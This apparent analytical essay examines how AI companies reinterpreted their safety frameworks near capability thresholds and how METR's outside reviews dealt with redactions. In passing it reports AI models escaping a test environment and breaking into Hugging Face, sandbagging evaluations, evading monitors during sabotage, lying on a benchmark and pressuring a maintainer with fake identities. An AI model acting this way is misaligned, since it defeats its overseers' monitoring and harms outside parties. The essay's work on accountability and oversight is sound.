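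He credits the old policy with one clear success. ASL-3 required strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), so teams across Anthropic worked together on a problem that some would otherwise have neglected. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can revise its roadmap goals, and its risk reports describe the risk without having to prove that it meets a standard. He expects this to make honest reporting easier. He concedes that the policy's text does not force a company to write a good report, and he relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports.

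### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's next announcement partly tested his argument. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold covers speed-ups Anthropic expects as well as those it has observed. The company based its finding on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done.

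Under the old policy, a similar finding would have left Anthropic to choose between a very costly slowdown and its escape clause. Under version 3.0, its main obligation at this threshold was to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so required much less of it, as Karnofsky's argument predicts. But its incentives had also changed, because a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to suggest that its technology is about to accelerate. The statement could be candid, exaggerated or both, and outsiders can't check an expectation as they could check a test score.

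### OpenAI's "ambiguous" clause

OpenAI kept its thresholds in early February 2026, when its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the first to pass all three of its cybersecurity tests. The tests cover competitive hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. The model completed 80% of the simulated attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote in the system card that passing all three tests did not prove the model had reached its "High" threshold for cyberattacks, but it applied the rating anyway because it could not rule this out.

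The dispute was over what a High rating required. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyberattacks. The safeguards column sets no further condition, but the risk column beside it refers to models that could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

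OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. In the system card, it said it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore violated California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

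The framework's text is less clear than Calvin suggests. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as OpenAI's response to long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's reading. The critics' interpretation of the safeguards column is still more natural, and OpenAI's factual claim was weak, because it admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. It also concedes that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report, so under the stricter reading it had more work to do before it could use the model widely inside the company.

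Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary. OpenAI could have amended the clause before launch, and critics could have argued about the amendment. Instead, it announced the narrower meaning in the document accompanying the release.

### Astra and the top category

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Critics thought this showed OpenAI had already reached "Critical", the category above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

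Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, though he acknowledged that the phrase about severity was open to dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about the rating. The company later described its earlier models as High, without explaining how the Hugging Face attack fell short of Critical.

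OpenAI was more forthcoming about its next model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the framework.

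The framework required more than that if "halt further development" means stopping all work on the model. OpenAI never did this. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It then continued with smaller runs and held back its largest one until 28 August. A more generous reading is that the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards, so OpenAI could end it by writing them down. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra arrived and had to work out the safeguards while the model was held up.

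OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company was rewriting the framework just as its models approached or reached the levels described in it.

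OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken full control of an operating system, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

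OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers told it to, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release the model. Publishing this finding at launch was against the company's interest, and the finding helps critics who think 27 days was too short.

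The Critical rating is weaker evidence of candour, because it also advertised the most capable hacking model OpenAI had ever sold. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that in July the company had divided that team's work among senior staff in other teams. The article cautioned that the order of events does not prove a connection.

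### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's safety framework of August 2025 contained an unusually simple rule. Before releasing a model, the company would require it to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. xAI later released a model that scored 71.9%.

That model failed the August 2025 rule by almost 22 points, and no reading of "fewer than half" can change that. The rule may still have been poor, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed and there is no obvious reason why catastrophe should become likely at 50%. A company that loses faith in such a limit can replace it and publish its reasons before the next release. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the company reconsidered the limit or chose to ignore the result.

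### Motive or honest correction

In these cases, companies may have reinterpreted their rules because following them had become expensive, or they may have corrected rules they wrote when they knew little about how dangerous models would develop. Changes near a threshold fit both explanations, since people rarely examine a rule closely until they have to apply it.

| Rule | Result | Change or new reading |
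|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: guard weights against insiders | Claude Opus 4 released at ASL-3, 22 May 2025 | 14 May 2025, eight days before |
| Anthropic: junior-researcher threshold | Opus 4.6 found to fall short, with difficulty, 10 February 2026 | 24 February 2026, two weeks after |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards at High | GPT-5.3-Codex rated High, early February 2026 | In the same system card |
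| OpenAI: halt at Critical | Critical not ruled out for Astra, 7 August 2026 | Rewrite announced 18 August, 11 days after |

In the first three rows, the company chose the less demanding option, which supports the theory's prediction that companies loosen rules mostly when a result nears a threshold. But the table is a biased sample because it includes only cases where a result came close. Anthropic's log also records changes that made its policy stricter. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Neither change came when a result would have made it burdensome. A company tightening a rule just before the rule became burdensome would be much better evidence of honest correction.

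Reliably dated private drafts would also help separate the explanations. Karnofsky's year of work on the rewrite counts against the idea that Opus 4.6 prompted it. The approaching thresholds may still have motivated him, because he wanted to act before the higher ones arrived and thought that might be soon. A hash commitment to an early draft would let a company prove when it first proposed a change, without publishing the draft.

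Published comparisons of old and new wording make it harder to hide a change. Anthropic's log links to marked-up comparisons for four versions, including the one with the May 2025 footnote, so readers can find even that small change. It has none for version 3.0, the largest change, probably because a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be unreadable. GovAI published a comparison for that version instead. OpenAI announced its new reading of the High safeguards in a note deep inside a long system card.

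The most informative evidence comes from decisions companies made against their own interests. Anthropic applied ASL-3 without proof that Opus 4 needed it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and Astra Critical when it could have argued for further tests. Both companies were fairly cautious in rating their models but more lenient about what the ratings obliged them to do. That is hard to explain if they were simply hiding bad results. It fits companies that take the danger seriously but find the promised response too burdensome, and then look for an acceptable way to reinterpret or revise it. The attack on Hugging Face is a possible exception, since OpenAI has not explained why the models involved did not count as Critical.

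### How a strict consequence can distort the result

A company that has rated its models honestly so far may find it harder to do so as the stakes rise. Suppose that crossing the 30-point threshold in the invented biology study would oblige the company to pause development at a cost of $500 million. Suppose also that outsiders would have a one in ten chance of discovering that it had falsely reported a result below the threshold. A company that cared only about money would misreport the result unless the penalty for being caught exceeded $5 billion. If crossing the threshold required only an extra report costing $5 million, the penalty would only need to exceed $50 million. At the same odds of discovery, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter misreporting only when an honest result cost the company less than $100,000.

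The company could distort its findings without falsifying anything. The study's confidence interval contains the threshold, so staff could describe the result as below it and believe what they wrote. They could also put less effort into drawing out the next model's abilities. Publishing every result on time would not correct either distortion.

Karnofsky's solution is to lower the cost of admitting danger. This probably does make reports more honest, but it gives up some of the pressure that produced Anthropic's jailbreak defences. A company could keep a strict consequence and protect the result in other ways:

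- It could fix the hours of elicitation before the test and publish the scores on a set date, whether or not it has decided which side of the threshold they fall on.
- An outsider with no stake in the launch could make that decision.
- Any change to the rule could apply only to models whose testing has not yet begun. Anthropic's footnote would then have had to wait until after Opus 4.
- Until the company amends an ambiguous clause, the stricter reading could apply. OpenAI would then have had to add the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or delay using it widely.

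The last two rules would sometimes hold a company to a requirement it has good reason to think is mistaken. An exception would need approval from someone outside the company and a public explanation before the release.

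## Outside reviewers who saw the unpublished evidence

An outside reviewer who reads a company's internal files can compare them with what the company told the public. Such comparisons are the most direct evidence available on withholding. Turner's team did something similar when it compared journal articles with the FDA's records of antidepressant trials. But the FDA can demand those records, while reviewers of AI companies mostly see what the companies agree to show them.

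METR, a non-profit evaluator, has published a series of such reviews since October 2025, mostly of Anthropic. They cover the risk that AI models will sabotage their developers' work or greatly speed up AI research. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The reviews therefore show how a company reports uncomfortable findings in general, but not how it would report a biology result.

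### The pilot of October 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of a report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, along with the redacted version it planned to publish. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models and the status of internal research. METR thought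 all the cuts were justified.

Only two of the cuts mattered to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic disclosed in the public report that it had shared this information with the reviewers, so readers could see that METR had relied on something they could not check.

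METR also used a checklist to look for things Anthropic might not have mentioned. For example, METR asked the company to confirm that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose. It also asked Anthropic to confirm that the company knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities.

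That item resembles the statement of completeness in Milgrom's theory of disclosure, which buyers must be able to check. METR couldn't fully check the item, but a company that signs such a statement while hiding something has lied, which is riskier than staying silent. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew they were wrong or incomplete could object. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

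The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning models write out before they act. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This was probably an honest error, since a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to investigate and correct it. A publication rule would not have caught the error, because Anthropic would have complied by publishing the wrong answer.

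METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could read the review before publication. Both sides understood informally that Anthropic would use this right only to protect confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have stopped a developer who was trying to game the review.

The published review also leaves out some of the argument between Anthropic and the reviewers. An earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report between drafts. Readers of the final review can't tell how many of the report's original weaknesses an outsider had to point out.

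### A survey of 16 employees

In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one of the version it expected after corrections. In March it did this for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and told readers to rely on the review of the original. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting arguments weak. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested they might have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

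METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was published in May and was harsher. It examined the claim that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

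Eleven of the 16 participants chose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify what they meant, then wrote in the risk report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. The company had disclosed the five answers and the follow-up in its system card, but METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct summary was that 15 people thought the model probably fell short and one had not answered.

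The corrected count is still weak evidence. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 15 people had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same result. Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, which could push the total in one direction. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured these people, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title also named the safety level it would help rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".

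METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support that conclusion. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. A plan written before the survey could have prevented most of the survey's faults by setting the possible answers, the wording, the rule for contacting people again and the treatment of missing answers.

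Under the terms of this review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted nothing. It also held a general veto over publication, which METR wanted to remove from future agreements. The veto was weaker because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. In this case the announcement partly substituted for a right to publish, as the economic models of disclosure predict.

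### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts it could release before it wrote the public report. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

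No company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response. METR also issued a general statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. They did remove some interesting supporting details, and METR decided which removals were important enough to mention.

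The weakest term let any company leave the pilot silently until it had approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had taken part, received an alarming private report and withdrawn, the public report could look the same. Nothing suggests this happened, but a reader can't rule it out, so a company's absence from the report is not evidence either way. METR could fix this by naming the participants on the first day.

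METR was unusually frank about its restraint. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said it made some of these choices because it needed good relationships with the companies. A commenter on METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary scheme, although a company hoping to use METR's report as a seal of approval would not have wanted METR to publish these admissions.

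### How the terms changed

| METR review | Who could redact | What METR could disclose about redactions | Who could stop publication | What the companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Anthropic, to protect confidential information | Whether the cuts in Anthropic's own report were justified and affected METR's view | Anthropic reviewed the text, on an informal understanding that it would not touch the conclusions | Nothing from METR's review |
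| Automated research section, May 2026 | Anthropic, to protect sensitive information | That Anthropic had redacted something | Anthropic, through a general veto | Nothing |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Each company, for non-public information about itself | Any cut that METR considered highly relevant | Nobody, but a company could leave silently | Some supporting details |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Anthropic, for any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted something, and whether the findings depended on it | METR controlled its conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

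Over 13 months METR gained more freedom to publish its conclusions, but the share of its evidence that it could publish fell, possibly because it had gained deeper access. The 2025 pilot relied mostly on documents Anthropic had written about a model's safety, whereas the November assessment used internal data on how the company trains its models, which competitors would want to see.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

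METR's latest assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

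METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and that without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

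The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and no lasting change of pace. The scores of newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Seeing those unpublished scores would have changed an outsider's view of the trend.

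Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help its rivals speed up their work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing items include estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

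Anthropic gave both safety and commercial reasons for the redactions. Methods for speeding up AI research could make a dangerous race faster, and they are also among an AI company's most valuable secrets. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded these reasons without endorsing them, and thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

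Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion and removed the details behind it, so the redactions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. They could still add to hype, since a company about to sell shares benefits from a claim of rapid progress that the public can't check. This is less of a worry because METR saw the hidden evidence and still arrived at a figure near two, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

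The public heard more about the central estimate than about its uncertainty. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, summarised the finding as development happening "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

### The two versions of the August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the point at which its policy treats the acceleration as dramatic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from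 the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This is the clearest documented case of a company being more reassuring in public than in private. The difference is small, and the public sentence was a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess. But Anthropic left out its doubt about whether it had crossed its own threshold, which was the most important thing for a reader to know. Under the rule for the invented biology study, Anthropic would have had to report the question as unresolved.

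METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, five days before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that the review may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic was also preparing its share sale and had its own reasons to settle the question.

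### When an outside review becomes compulsory

Anthropic agreed to all these reviews voluntarily. Its scaling policy requires that an outside reviewer read the whole risk report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has significantly redacted the published version. This gives Anthropic a useful incentive to publish more, since it can avoid the requirement by doing so.

Anthropic intends its threshold for automated research to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. It declared in November that it had met the threshold, so the capability condition appears to hold. The policy also lists review by at least one "disinterested external party" among the measures planned for this level. The threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so although Anthropic could argue that its finding concerned future models and that no current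 model is highly capable, that reading is strained.

Whether the duty to get a review applies in practice also depends on how much Anthropic redacts from its next risk report, which it must publish by February 2027. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether it considers the duty triggered. If it redacts that report as heavily as it redacted METR's assessment, it will be hard to argue that a review is optional.

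The trigger is weak because Anthropic decides when a model counts as highly capable. If METR is right that the July models may already have crossed the threshold, the August report might have needed a compulsory review. METR reviewed one section of it, but published that review about three months after the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did include a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. A company's own model can find errors in an argument, but it is not a disinterested reviewer.

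### Access, money and independence

METR is funded by donations. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Reviewers' dependence on companies for access is harder to avoid. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. During the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike the FDA, METR could not require the check, and it can only tell readers when a check did not happen.

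So far Anthropic has not punished METR for criticism. In May METR judged the company's evidence inadequate, but by August METR had wider access than before. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to that of employees and would publish the results of their risk assessments. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the arrangement covers six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. One company's good behaviour is limited evidence, especially since Anthropic had just promised stronger outside assessment and wanted credit for it. A company that reacted badly to criticism could stop inviting reviewers.

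Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part. The operational part is difficult for any evaluator, since the companies it evaluates own the models and data it needs. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and having several reviewers should reduce the influence of any one relationship.

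The UK's AI Security Institute drafts its report and headline statements before it gets access to a model, which makes it hard to soften the wording afterwards to please a company. METR's reviews, by contrast, have usually begun with a report the company had already written, and METR's agreements mainly limit what the company can remove. Drafting in advance would work well alongside such limits. An outside tester can also have embarrassing results of its own. Bot Mutiny reports that, in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

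Outside reviewers can also find a problem but be unable to confirm that the company has fixed it. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that better auditors would not be enough. In her view, the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is too young for anyone to certify a company as safe, and researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. She was writing for herself, not for METR. Her argument applies directly to the November assessment, where researchers who might have found a better method or a mistake could not see most of the key evidence. It applies less well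 to a dangerous biology protocol, because not every scientist should be able to inspect one.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a trade-off for getting the report. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version, which would let people see the evidence without needing Anthropic's permission. A subpoena does not guarantee a full answer, however. California alleges that its subpoenas to OpenAI produced blog posts and redacted messages, while METR spent 11 weeks reading Anthropic's internal training data with the company's permission.
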